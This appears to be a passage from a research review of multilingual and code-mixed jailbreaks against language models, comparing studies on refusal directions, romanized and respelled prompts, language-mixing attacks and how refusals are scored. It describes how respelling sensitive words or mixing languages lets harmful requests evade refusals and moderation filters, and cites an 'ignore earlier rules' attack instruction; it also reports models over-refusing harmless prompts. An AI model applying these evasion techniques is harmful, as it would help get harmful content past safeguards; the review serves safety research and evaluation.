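Ivanova extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen 2.5 14B. Before any intervention, the model complied with 24.7% of harmful prompts in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. The Belarusian refusal direction worked almost as well as the English one, but removing the Bashkir direction barely changed compliance in English, from 4.9% to 6%. So the direction transfers best from languages in which the model already refuses. Adding the English direction reduced compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

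Translated attacks may work despite the shared direction because they produce too little activation along it.

### Missing signals and weak signals

Ifebi and colleagues model refusal as a threshold. The model refuses a prompt x if

r̂ · h(x) > τ

where the left side is the component of the activation along the refusal direction, and τ is the threshold. There are then two ways for a refusal to fail. The model may not represent the harm at all, or it may represent it too weakly to cross the threshold.

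In a toy version, each activation has only two numbers, the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the threshold is 2. The score for an activation (a, b) is 0.6a + 0.8b.

| Form of the prompt | Harmful prompt | Score | Harmless twin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 3) | 3.0 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| Weak signal | (1, 1) | 1.4 | (1, −1) | −0.2 |
| Missing signal | (1, 0) | 0.6 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |

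Only the English attack is refused. Lowering the threshold to 1 would also stop the weak-signal attack without blocking any harmless twin. When the signal is missing, the harmful prompt and its twin have the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

The best evidence for weak signals comes from Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They tested three models in 23 languages, including the same Llama and Qwen versions as Minionese. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. A direction computed only from high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages. For most languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher along this direction than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time (chance is 50%). But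 harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and adding more of the direction often restored the refusal.

Ifebi and colleagues also trained probes (simple classifiers) on the activations to separate harmful prompts from their twins. In tiers 1 to 3, the probes did well even for languages where translation attacks often succeeded, which supports the weak-signal account. For Yoruba and Zulu, their performance fell close to chance in the late layers, which suggests that the signal is missing.

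Aziz and colleagues found a more readable signal in Yoruba, but they used middle layers and an easier comparison. Their harmless prompts are ordinary instructions that differ from the harmful ones in topic as well as harm, whereas the Minionese twins have closely matching wording. A probe that separates Aziz's prompts may therefore be detecting topic rather than a representation of harm. The experiments that add or remove a direction are stronger evidence, because they change what the model does.

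The Minionese threshold is hard to interpret. The paper sets τ at 0.95 for every layer and gives no unit. Harmful and harmless English prompts are 9.7 apart along the main refusal direction in Qwen and 2.8 apart in Llama, so the same cut-off can't mean the same thing in both models unless the researchers first rescaled the scores.

Their comparison of harm and refusal signals across languages also fits poorly with the threshold account. If a weak harm signal caused weak refusal, languages with a stronger harm signal should have a stronger refusal signal too. The correlation was +0.53 for Qwen but −0.68 for Llama and −0.79 for Aya. The researchers conclude that the two signals are separate. That may be right, but it doesn't support their claim that refusal fails for lack of input from the harm signal.

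Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a more complicated pattern in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. Its harm directions in English and five Indian languages were almost the same in a middle layer, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 (1 means identical directions and 0 means right angles). But the change that accompanied a refusal was nearly at right angles to the harm direction, with an absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.10.

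The two still seem to be causally connected. Adding the harm direction at every step of the answer restored refusal in 65% of cases where the model had complied with a harmful request, but caused refusals for only 4% of harmless prompts. Later processing differed by language, however. The parts of the network most associated with harm overlapped substantially between English and the Indian languages in the middle layer, but hardly at all in the last. A model can therefore detect harm in Hindi much as it does in English and still need Hindi examples to turn that detection into a refusal.

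*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), however, found only a weak connection between low-resource prompts and the activation patterns for safety in English, though it describes this evidence as correlational. The balance probably differs by language and model. After Aziz and colleagues calibrated their intervention, most of Qwen's remaining failures were prompts their classifier had correctly flagged but the model still did not refuse. Almost all of Gemma's were prompts the classifier had missed.

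### The untested causes

Ifebi and colleagues also propose explanations for transliteration and switching. They argue that romanizing a prompt makes the model's representation of harm collapse before it can trigger refusal, and that switching languages within a prompt disrupts how the model handles language identity, whether or not it represents the harm well.

The measurements don't test either claim. The researchers used ordinary translation for all their plots of how well harmful and harmless prompts separate, how well the probes work, how far the languages' harm representations diverge, and how harm relates to refusal. A further analysis breaks the refusal directions down by language but doesn't compare the four transformations. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for their causal explanations is correlational, and they leave a direct test of the switching explanation to future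 work.

Minionese argues for a separate cause mainly because switching succeeds at a steady rate across tiers. The rate could also be steady for a simpler reason: the program always translates the harmful words, so less of the harm is in English, where the refusal signal is strongest. *Safety Targeted Embedding Exploit via Refinement* (Cahyono, 2026) found that refused attack prompts on Llama 3 8B scored an average of +3.6 along the refusal direction, while unrefused ones averaged −1.2. This result favours a weak signal over a separate route for switching.

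A missing signal is plausible for romanized text, because a model that can't read toneless pinyin can't recognise harm in it. But such a model can't give a useful harmful answer either, so this explanation works best for cases the scoring wrongly counts as successful attacks. If a model understands romanized Hindi well enough to answer a harmful request in detail, its representation of the meaning can't have collapsed completely.

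### Predictions for training data

If the signal is weak, a few examples in the new form should help, as long as they include harmless prompts to keep the threshold from falling too far. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts per low-resource language to calibrate a method that adds the harm direction to prompts it classifies as harmful and removes it from the rest. Average refusal of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. They did not retrain the models, so fine-tuning on the same examples might work differently.

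Translated data in other languages might be enough, but the evidence is mixed. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained on four of ten test languages and reports that safety carried over to low-resource languages it had left out. When Aziz and colleagues calibrated their method using only high-resource languages, Qwen and Gemma improved but Llama got worse. After they added the 32 pairs in the target language, Llama also ended up better than before.

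If the signal is missing, refusal examples alone may only teach the model to refuse the written form. The model would first need to learn to read that form, and ordinary harmless text might teach this better than attacks. In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on English, Dutch and Chinese text with added code-switching. The code-switching brought the models' representations of parallel texts closer together, especially across scripts, and the effect lasted through later training on text in one language at a time. Whether refusals would show a similar gain is an open question.

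If switching itself disrupts refusal, translated data should offer little protection however many languages it covers, because none of it contains a switch. Training on mixed Hindi-English attacks should then also protect against Korean-English ones. Under the weak-signal account, the benefit should depend more on which languages the training data contains. An experimenter could distinguish the two accounts by training on one language pair and testing on another, with harmless prompts in both.

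Zhao and colleagues have already tested part of this on two of the Minionese models in their MPO experiment. Training on translated data alone protected Llama 3.1 8B against nearly all the CSRT prompts, which is strong evidence that the training data doesn't have to include switching, at least for Llama. Qwen 2.5 7B gained much less.

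## South Asian languages in Latin letters: results that disagree

Minionese found that romanizing Hindi prompts made attacks on Llama 3.1 far more successful. Two 2025 studies that used Hindi-English closer to what people type also found weaker safety behaviour. IndicJR, a February 2026 benchmark covering twelve South Asian languages, instead found a higher jailbreak success rate for native script (75.5%) than for romanized text (41.6%). The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the 2025 studies counted harmful answers, while IndicJR counted how often models agreed to do harmless tasks.

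### Hindi-English with ordinary and altered spelling

Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Code-Mixed Phonetic Perturbations for Red-Teaming LLMs*, took 460 harmful English questions from existing test sets and reworded each as a hypothetical scenario. They then rewrote the scenarios as Hindi-English in Latin letters. Their method, CMP-RT, is named for a further version in which they also misspelled some sensitive words by hand while keeping the sound, as someone might write "dezain" for "design". GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was harmful and, if it wasn't a refusal, whether it was relevant. Each cell below gives the figures for English, then Hindi-English, then the respelled version.

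| Model | Attack success | Relevant answers, refusals excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% → 25% → 50% | 100% → 99% → 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% → 34% → 63% | 99% → 98% → 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24% → 65% → 55% | 98% → 89% → 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% → 74% → 68% | 99% → 94% → 74% |

Ordinary Hindi-English raised attack success in all four models. Respelling raised it further only in GPT-4o-mini and Llama, which still gave relevant answers. Gemma and Mistral often gave answers unrelated to the question, so misspelling helps an attacker only while the model can still read the text. GPT-4o-mini graded its own answers here, but its scores closely matched those of three volunteers on the samples they checked.

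The respelled version also uses some different words from the ordinary one. In one pair that the paper prints, formal Hindi words replace several English ones, including a sensitive word. Some of Llama's rise from 34% to 63% may therefore come from the extra Hindi rather than the respelling.

Aswal and Jaiswal also turned the same scenarios into ten-language mixtures, following Yoo and colleagues' recipe for CSRT. These prompts succeeded 23% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 31% on Llama, about as often as ordinary Hindi-English, which mixes two languages the models handled well. But the ten-language prompts caused far more confusion. When the models didn't refuse, only 56% of GPT-4o-mini's answers and 43% of Llama's were relevant, compared with 99% and 98% for Hindi-English.

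Respelling also affected filtering. OpenAI's moderation service flagged about 61% of the English prompts and 7.4% of the respelled ones. Mixing languages without deliberate misspelling may have a much smaller effect. In *Going PLACES* (2026), people wrote mixed-language prompts for image generators, and 2.13% of all the prompts were rated unsafe in English translation but safe in the original.

Aswal and Jaiswal's own image tests include an opposite result. With Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the success rate fell from 30% in English to 19% in Hindi-English. The model refused fewer prompts in Hindi-English (27, compared with 34 in English), but Google's separate content filter blocked more (58, compared with 39).

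The other 2025 study covers more languages. Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, mixed English with ten languages, using the other language for the grammar and about 60% of the content. They had 814 prompts about widely recognised harms and about 30 more per culture on local sensitivities, such as caste. GPT-4o judged the answers. These are the Hindi results, with English prompts first and mixed prompts second:

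| Model | General harms | Local harms |
|---|---|---|
| Phi 4B | 5.41% → 74.15% | 45.00% → 72.20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.19% → 65.25% | 80.00% → 93.14% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.92% → 73.10% | 75.00% → 86.26% |

The English rates for general harms match whole numbers of prompts out of 74 (29/74 is 39.19%), but the mixed-language rates don't, so the two sets of rates were probably calculated from different numbers of answers. Native speakers also disagreed with GPT-4o's labels on 16.7% of a Hindi sample. Neither problem could plausibly turn a rate of 5% into 74%, so the rate did increase, though the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

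### Which words push towards refusal

Both studies used integrated gradients, a method that divides a model's score for a particular answer among the parts of the input. The contribution of input value i is

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

where x is the actual input, b is a neutral baseline and F is the score for the answer. The calculation moves from the baseline to the prompt in small steps and adds up how much each value changes the score on the way. The contributions sum to F(x) − F(b). If the score for a refusal rises from 0 to 4 and one word contributes 3, the refusal depends mostly on that word.

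Aswal and Jaiswal measured how much each word contributed to a refusal by Llama 3. In their English example, the sensitive words contributed most. These words kept their influence in Hindi-English when they had their normal English spelling, but when they were respelled, the tokenizer split them into different pieces that contributed little. The researchers conclude that tokenization is the weak point. That is plausible, but they chose the prompts for this analysis because respelling had worked on them, and they did not test the idea by changing the tokenizer.

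Banerjee and colleagues ranked the words in each prompt by contribution and calculated a drift for each word:

drift = 1/(rank in the English prompt) − 1/(rank in the mixed prompt)

A word that falls from first to fourth place has a drift of 0.75, while one that falls from fifth to twentieth has only 0.15. Where the English answer was safe and the mixed answer harmful, harmful words lost much of their rank. However, each word's contribution was measured toward a safe answer in English and a harmful answer in the mixed version. A word that matters for a refusal may matter less for a different text, so the drop could be a result of the failure, not its cause. Aswal and Jaiswal avoided this problem by using a refusal as the target for every version.

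Banerjee and colleagues also gave Mistral English questions with only the most toxic words translated and asked for a mixed-language answer. In Bengali, the success rate was 28% with one toxic word translated and 18% with two, compared with 64% for full mixing and 20% for plain English. When they instead translated words that were less toxic, the average success rate across languages was about 64%, close to the 72% for full mixing. They conclude that the context around toxic words matters more than the words themselves.

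Another possible explanation is that the request for a mixed answer caused much of the increase in success. Prompts with a single unremarkable word translated succeeded around 64% of the time, compared with an average of 18% in English. The translations of toxic words may also have been milder than the originals, as one printed example suggests. A control with an unchanged English question and the same request for a mixed answer could settle this, but the paper does not report one.

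These results appear to conflict with CMP-RT, where disguising the sensitive words seems to matter most. Both findings could hold if a translated word is still familiar to the model but a misspelled word breaks into unfamiliar pieces. Neither study compared translating words with respelling those same words.

### IndicJR's harmless jailbreaks

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 models on 45,216 prompts in Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu. The models included GPT-4o, Grok-4, Llama 3.1 405B and the Indian-language model Sarvam 1. *IndicJR* scored the answers with fixed rules instead of a judge model, which makes the scores easy to reproduce.

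The benchmark has two tracks. In the JSON track, the model must return a decision (REFUSE, COMPLY or ABSTAIN) and a short justification in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Broken JSON counts as ABSTAIN. In the free-text track, a program searches the answer for refusal phrases in the relevant language, and an attacked prompt counts as a successful jailbreak if the program finds none.

Most of the prompts wrap harmless Wikipedia text in attack instructions, such as an order to ignore earlier rules. In one Odia example, the text is about how a door closes an entrance and protects the house, and the attack is an instruction to answer in YAML, another data format. The model chose COMPLY and added a justification about geography and population. The benchmark scored this irrelevant, harmless answer as a successful jailbreak.

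In free text, attacks succeeded between 93% and 100% of the time for every model. The JSON format itself caused many refusals. GPT-4o refused 65.4% of harmless tasks in JSON even without an attack, and none in free text.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri tested different scripts only in the JSON track. They romanized the prompts with a transliteration program. Their third form, "mixed", alternates native-script and romanized lines, so it isn't Hindi-English code-switching.

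| Language | Native script | Romanized | Alternating lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 75.0% | 39.4% | 50.5% |
| Bengali | 76.7% | 41.0% | 56.6% |
| Tamil | 67.9% | 44.8% | 57.5% |
| Urdu | 80.0% | 36.9% | 36.4% |
| Twelve-language average | 75.5% | 41.6% | 48.8% |

The effect varied greatly between models. Romanization lowered the rate by 63.6 points for Gemma 2 9B and 53.4 for Llama 3.1 405B, but by only 9.2 for GPT-4o, 1.5 for Qwen 1.5 7B and 0.1 for Sarvam 1.

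It isn't clear how the jailbreak success rate treats abstentions. Sarvam 1 has a success rate of 95.9% and an abstention rate of 84.9%, which can't both be shares of the same set of answers. The success rate may exclude abstentions, although the paper describes the ABSTAIN rule as a way to avoid inflating that rate.

The choice of denominator affects what a fall in compliance means. Suppose a model answers 100 native-script prompts with 60 COMPLY, 20 REFUSE and 20 ABSTAIN, and the romanized versions with 30, 10 and 60. As a share of all answers, compliance falls from 60% to 30%. As a share of COMPLY and REFUSE answers only, it stays at 75%. The first measure can therefore make broken output look like safer behavior. An attack that demands YAML makes this problem worse, because a model that obeys it may produce invalid JSON, which counts as ABSTAIN.

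### Why the results differ

The largest difference comes from the design. A fall in IndicJR means that models agreed to fewer harmless tasks, which is weak evidence that they would answer fewer harmful requests. The paper opens with a harmful Odia request that several models answered when it was written in native script and often refused when it was romanized. But this is one example, and the paper does not break down its results for the benchmark's plainly harmful prompts by script.

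Output format may explain the disagreement, but this has been only partly tested. The two tracks show that requiring JSON produces many refusals. The free-text track had no romanized prompts, however, so it is unknown whether romanization would also lower compliance there. It could hardly raise compliance, which was already near 100%.

The studies also start from different baselines. Both 2025 studies compare mixed prompts with English, while IndicJR compares romanized text with native script. All three could be right about the direction if a model refused most often in English, less often in romanized Hindi and least often in Devanagari. Neither 2025 study tested plain Hindi, so their results don't separate the effect of mixing from the effect of leaving English. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) tested factual answers and found that Llama 3.1 was faithful to the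 facts in 86.4% of English answers, 24.2% of Hindi ones and 24.4% of Hindi-English ones, so nearly all the loss came from leaving English. Refusals might follow the same pattern, but that is a guess.

Poor comprehension could explain part of IndicJR's fall, since a confused model may abstain or break the format. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in 3,153 real WhatsApp messages about maternal and newborn health. Four leading models had to sort the messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and cases with insufficient information. They wrongly chose "insufficient information" for 12.8% of non-emergencies in native script and 25.2% of romanized ones. When GPT-4o converted the romanized messages back to native script, its accuracy score (a weighted F1) rose from 75.9% to 80.1%.

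But failure to understand doesn't fully explain the results there either. Khullar and colleagues had a judge model read one model's reasoning on romanized versions of standard health questions. The judge rated the message as understood in 91.8% of the model's Hindi errors, but in only 30.9% of its Telugu errors. If poor comprehension drove the fall in IndicJR, Telugu should have fallen further than Hindi, but it fell by 30 points and Hindi by 36. The two studies tested different models, so this is only weak evidence against that explanation.

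Newer models still lose some accuracy on romanized text. In *Indi-RomCoM*, Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested instructions that mix English with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil in Latin letters. Across seven tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 68.7% in English to 61.2% in the most densely mixed form, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 61.4% to 54.1%. Neither IndicJR nor the 2025 safety studies tested these models.

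Pattnayak and Chowdhuri point to tokenization as an explanation. They report correlations of about 0.28 to 0.32 between the share of Latin letters and the change in rate, which would account for at most a tenth of the variation (0.32² ≈ 0.10). The positive sign is also odd, because they define the change as the romanized rate minus the native rate. More Latin text would then go with a smaller fall, or a rise.

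The choice of models matters, but size alone can't explain why the results disagree. Gemma 1.1 7B became much less safe on Aswal and Jaiswal's mixed prompts, while the slightly larger Gemma 2 9B had the steepest fall in IndicJR. Regular, machine-made spelling may contribute, but it can't be the full explanation because Minionese used it too. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri acknowledge that their transliteration may miss the irregular spelling of real users, but they did not compare the two.

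An experiment could separate these explanations by putting the same harmful requests into English, Hindi in its native script, machine-romanized Hindi, human-romanized Hindi and mixed Hindi-English. The models would answer freely, and their answers would be scored separately for harm and relevance.

### Thousands of spellings for one sentence

The difference between machine and human romanization matters for training data whichever study is right about safety. A regular scheme gives each word one spelling. For example, the program in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) always turns नेपाल into "nepala", though people usually write "Nepal". A developer who knows the scheme needs only one romanized copy of each training prompt to match its spellings.

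Informal spelling has no such rule. *Bollyrics* (2020), a project that generates Hindi song lyrics, counts 64 (2⁶) ways to write "ye jaruri hai" ("it is necessary"), because a writer can choose between two spellings, such as "j" or "z", in six places. People also drop vowels, repeat letters for emphasis and abbreviate, as *Automatic Normalization of Word Variations in Code-Mixed Social Media Text* (2018) describes. Even English loanwords vary. In the word lists of *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script* (2020), "temple" appears three times in its normal spelling and once in a phonetic one.

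Benton, Gutkin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification*, report an average of 2.8 recorded spellings per word in those lists, across 11 languages. If every word in a ten-word sentence had 2.8 spellings, the sentence could be written in about 30,000 ways (2.8¹⁰). Some would be much more common than others, but one romanized training example covers only one.

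In a study of programs that identify the language of a romanized sentence, Benton and colleagues also show that regular spelling can be misleading. An earlier team had trained such a program on the output of IndicXlit, a transliteration system that always spells a word the same way. The program scored 96.0% on test sentences romanized by IndicXlit, but only 80.4% on sentences romanized by people. IndicXlit comes from the same transliteration project that IndicJR cites for its prompts.

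Their remedy was to vary the spelling at random. For each word, a transliteration model proposed eight spellings r₁ to r₈ with scores s₁ to s₈, and the program picked one with probability

P(rᵢ) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

so that likelier spellings appeared more often. With otherwise identical training text, this raised the accuracy of a simple classifier on human romanization from 81.3% to 88.2%. When the researchers combined the varied text with the IndicXlit text, accuracy was 88.9% with one varied copy and 89.4% with ten, so most of the gain came from the first.

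The same method could add ordinary spelling variation to safety data, but identifying a language is easier than recognising a harmful request. It would also favour likely spellings over the unlikely ones an attacker can look for. Aswal and Jaiswal tried to automate their respelling by fine-tuning Llama 3 on their handmade examples. The resulting attacks succeeded 46% of the time on a different set of requests, compared with 63% for the handmade prompts. The fine-tuned model sometimes garbled sensitive words beyond recognition, so training examples made this way could be labelled "unsafe" even though nobody can read the request.

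Harmless text needs the same variation. Aswal and Jaiswal measured perplexity, which is higher for text that a language model predicts less well. Respelling raised it from 23.4 to 419.8 for their harmful English prompts and from 26.0 to 440.2 for comparable harmless ones. A filter that blocked high-perplexity text would stop both kinds of respelled prompt, and so might a model whose training data included informal spelling only in attacks.

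## Tiny Aya and SpeechJBB: telling refusal from misunderstanding

A model that misreads a harmful prompt may reply without refusing or helping. Minionese counted such replies as successful attacks, while Yoo and colleagues counted them as failed ones. Two 2026 projects on mixed-language prompts, one using text and the other speech, counted them separately. In the text project, a model that looked 96% safe had refused only 66% of the harmful prompts.

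### Confused replies from Tiny Aya

Tiny Aya is a family of small open models from Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere. The general version, Tiny Aya Global, has 3.35 billion parameters and covers more than 70 languages, according to the *Model Card for tiny-aya-global*. Cohere's *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026) describes a programme in which volunteers, with mentors from the company, built on the model or tested it. One team tested its safety on mixed-language text.

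Cohere Labs reports that the team took its material from recent news, so that similar prompts were less likely to be in the model's training data. The topics covered seven categories of harm, including cybercrime, fraud and hate speech. The team generated harmful prompts that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian, and native or near-native speakers checked them. A judge model then classified the replies.

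Many replies fitted neither "harmful" nor "not harmful" well, so the team added a third label, "confused". Some of these replies were in the wrong language, some treated the prompt as a text to translate, and some made no sense. For example, a confused reply to the harmless request "Exam se pehle main apni handwriting kaise improve karun?" might only translate it into English, or might consist of a few sentences in Romanian about exams.

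These are the results for Tiny Aya Global before the team did any fine-tuning:

| Reply to a harmful prompt | Share | Label in a two-way score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 66% | Safe |
| Confused | about 30% | Safe |
| Harmful answer | about 4% | Unsafe |

A two-way score adds the first two rows to get 96% safe, but 31% of those "safe" replies (30 of 96) are not refusals. If the model could read every prompt, its rate of harmful answers could be anywhere from 4%, if all the confused replies became refusals, to 34%, if they all became harmful answers. If they split in the same proportion as the other replies (4 harmful out of 70), the rate would be 5.7%. There is no particular reason to expect that split, since the prompts the model misread may differ from those it understood.

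The team also fine-tuned the model on harmful data to see how easily its safety would break. For models fine-tuned on English data, 44–45% of replies were confused. With one fine-tuning setting, harmful answers rose sharply after only 50 examples, while with another they stayed much lower. Researchers who try only one setting could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about their training data.

These results are preliminary. The write-up gives no sample sizes and no separate figures for Hindi and Romanian. It also gives no confusion rate for the same requests in a single language, so it can't show that mixing languages caused the 30% confusion rate. A model this small might misread plain Romanian too. The team suggests that the confusion comes from the model's multilingual architecture, but the results show only that it existed before their fine-tuning.

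Their proposed mechanism is an untested hypothesis that the refusal direction works reliably only when the model represents a prompt much as it represents English, and that its representations of mixed prompts can be too different. The team's direct evidence is an experiment with a single prompt. The model handled Hindi-English in Latin letters fairly smoothly, but adding a Chinese character disrupted its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The team wants more prompts and models before relying on this result. Aziz and colleagues found that a signal of harm usually survives in low-resource languages, though it is weaker. This makes a complete breakdown less likely, but they did not test mixed text.

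### Safety that depends on misreading

A model's failure to understand a harmful prompt protects users only until the model can understand it. Some evidence exists about what happens as models get better at understanding prompts, but it comes from prompts that each use a single language.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested models that could fetch a web page before answering a harmful request. In a separate test, the researchers asked each model to summarise the request's goal in English. Four small models (3 to 14 billion parameters) managed this for 99.2% of the English requests, but for only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in low-resource languages, depending on the language. After fetching the page, the same models gave harmful answers less often in the low-resource languages (52.7%) than in English (64.3%), which looks like better safety.

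The drop came mainly from requests the models had misunderstood. Excluding copyright requests, harmful answers to those fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in the low-resource languages. For requests the models had understood, the rate was 67.9% in English and 71.0% in the other languages. Four closed models understood far more of the low-resource requests, and their rate of harmful answers rose from 46.5% in English to 60.7% outside it.

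In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found a similar pattern in models that also read images, and called it "safety-by-failure". Two of the models had learned most of their languages only in late fine-tuning. In their weaker languages, they gave few unsafe answers but also few refusals. A third model, Qwen3-VL, was trained on multilingual data throughout and refused far more often. Its remaining unsafe answers were most common in the languages where the other two had looked safest.

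Better comprehension can also lead to proper refusals if the model receives safety training too. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Earth, a regional sibling of Tiny Aya Global, on harmful and harmless prompts paired with suitable answers in ten African languages and English. Many of the model's replies changed from text too garbled to be useful to refusals or safe redirections.

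The problem is worst in small models. The web-page study also automatically audited answers that its judge had labelled non-harmful. When the four small models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, 40.0% of these answers were real refusals, while 51.5% were complaints about the language or unusable. For the closed models, 77% to 91% were refusals, depending on the language. A two-way score is therefore much less misleading for a strong model, though still not exact.

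### SpeechJBB and its harmless twins

Poor comprehension could, in principle, explain the whole effect of mixing languages on a model's safety scores. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, June 2026) tested this on models that take speech as input. The study translated JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, into German, Spanish, French and Italian. GPT-4o then combined two language versions of each prompt, taking roughly half the words from each. A harmless German-English example would be "Wie kann ich meine handwriting before the exam verbessern?"

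A speech synthesizer read all the prompts in one voice, and a speaker with native or near-native command of all five languages checked the text and the audio. Each prompt had 15 versions: five in a single language, four mixing English with another language, and six mixing two languages other than English.

The nine models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3n, Gemma 4, Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni, Voxtral, SALMoNN and Audio Flamingo 3. GPT-4.1 labelled each reply to a harmful prompt as a refusal, a jailbreak or a deflection, meaning an off-topic reply. The last label comes from *TukaBench* and roughly matches Tiny Aya's "confused". The averages over all nine models were:

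| Speech | Harmful: refused | Harmful: deflected | Harmful: jailbroken | Harmless: answered | Harmless: deflected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.5% | 2.0% | 16.4% | 70.9% | 4.6% |
| English and another | 79.3% | 3.7% | 17.0% | 67.6% | 7.4% |
| Two others | 69.8% | 9.3% | 20.9% | 55.7% | 16.7% |

The harmless prompts show that mixing hurt comprehension. Deflections more than tripled between the first row and the last. That effect alone should have made jailbreaks rarer, because a model can't carry out a request it doesn't understand. But jailbreaks became more common, and their share of the replies that weren't deflections rose from 16.7% to 23.1%. Ceccatelli and colleagues conclude that mixing also weakens refusal, and their harmless control supports this much better than a comparison of harmful prompts alone would.

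The size of the effect is less certain. When the mixture included English, the jailbreak rate was only 0.6 points higher than for single-language speech. The 4.5-point rise for pairs without English may overstate the effect of mixing, because the single-language average includes English, which usually had the lowest jailbreak rate. That average was 16.39% across five languages, so the other four would have averaged at most 20.5% (16.39 × 5/4), even if no English attack had succeeded. Compared with those four languages, mixing therefore added between 0.4 and 4.5 points.

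Two human annotators checked 180 of the replies the judge had labelled. When the judge had called a reply a jailbreak, the annotators called it a deflection in 19% of their verdicts. They agreed with the judge least often (76.7%) on German and Italian, the only pair they checked that didn't include English. Some of the extra jailbreaks may therefore be requests the model misunderstood. The fall in refusals is more reliable, because the judge and the annotators almost never disagreed about whether a reply was a refusal or a jailbreak.

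SALMoNN's results show that a refusal rate can be misleading. It refused 72.0% of harmful prompts in single-language speech and 84.3% in mixtures without English, while its jailbreak rate fell from 24.8% to 10.7%. But it also refused 69.2% of the harmless prompts in those mixtures, and in a separate test it scored only 3.8% for transcribing ordinary speech. The judge counted empty replies as refusals, which may make refusal even harder to tell from misunderstanding. Voxtral, by contrast, answered 68.5% of the harmless prompts in mixtures without English and complied with 49.8% of the harmful ones, so it clearly understood many of them.

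The researchers also tested the models on spoken maths problems and topic recognition, but those tests used one language at a time. The matching harmless prompts are therefore better evidence of how well the models understood mixed-language speech.

### What to measure before and after training

A training study can go wrong in the same ways. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on harmful prompts in Hausa, a West African language, paired with safe answers. They reported a 100% refusal rate before training and after each of four training runs.

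That figure can't be a rate of real refusals. The judge had only two labels for harmful prompts, safe and unsafe, and it rated 96.2% of the untrained model's replies as low-quality language. When Aziz and colleagues had a judge check specifically for refusals, the same model refused 4.4% to 43.5% of harmful prompts in six other low-resource languages.

The reported refusal rate in the Hausa study stayed at 100% throughout, but the other scores changed. Fine-tuning on 3,000 examples raised the quality score of replies to harmful prompts from 0.02 to 0.24 (out of 1), but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 9.6% to 40.5%. A further round of preference tuning reduced those false refusals to 11.0%, but the quality score fell back to 0.02.

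Ceccatelli and colleagues got a comparable result without training, by instructing the audio models to reconstruct unclear or mixed requests in English and consider the intent before answering. Across all 15 versions, Voxtral's refusals of harmful prompts rose from 44.9% to 71.8%, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 7.2% to 69.0%. GPT-4o's refusals of harmful prompts barely rose (86.6% to 88.2%), while its refusals of harmless ones rose from 10.8% to 89.3%.

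Suppose a developer trains a model on mixed-language attacks, and the model starts with Tiny Aya's scores on harmful prompts. The other numbers below are invented. Each cell gives percentages.

| Model | Harmful: refused / confused / complied | Harmless: refused / confused / answered |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66 / 30 / 4 | 5 / 30 / 65 |
| Learns to read mixed text and refuse harm | 94 / 2 / 4 | 5 / 2 / 93 |
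| Learns to refuse mixed text | 94 / 2 / 4 | 90 / 2 / 8 |

The two-way safety score is 96% in every row, so training would seem to have had no effect if we used that score alone. Counting confused replies separately shows a change, but the two trained models still have identical results on harmful prompts. Only the harmless prompts show that the model in the last row over-refuses.

A model can refuse a prompt it doesn't understand, so comprehension needs its own test. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of AI assistants that see and hear what their user does, therefore scored refusal and understanding separately. One of the four possible outcomes is refusal without understanding, which CSRT's comprehension score can't detect. A training study could ask the model to summarise each harmful prompt in a separate conversation, and could also check whether it answers the harmless twins correctly.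 Both tests are imperfect, because the summary comes from a different conversation than the refusal and the twin is a different request.

The study would need to measure refusal, compliance and comprehension before and after training, on both the mixed prompts and single-language versions of the same requests. Without the single-language versions, researchers could mistake a general improvement in Hindi for one specific to mixed text.

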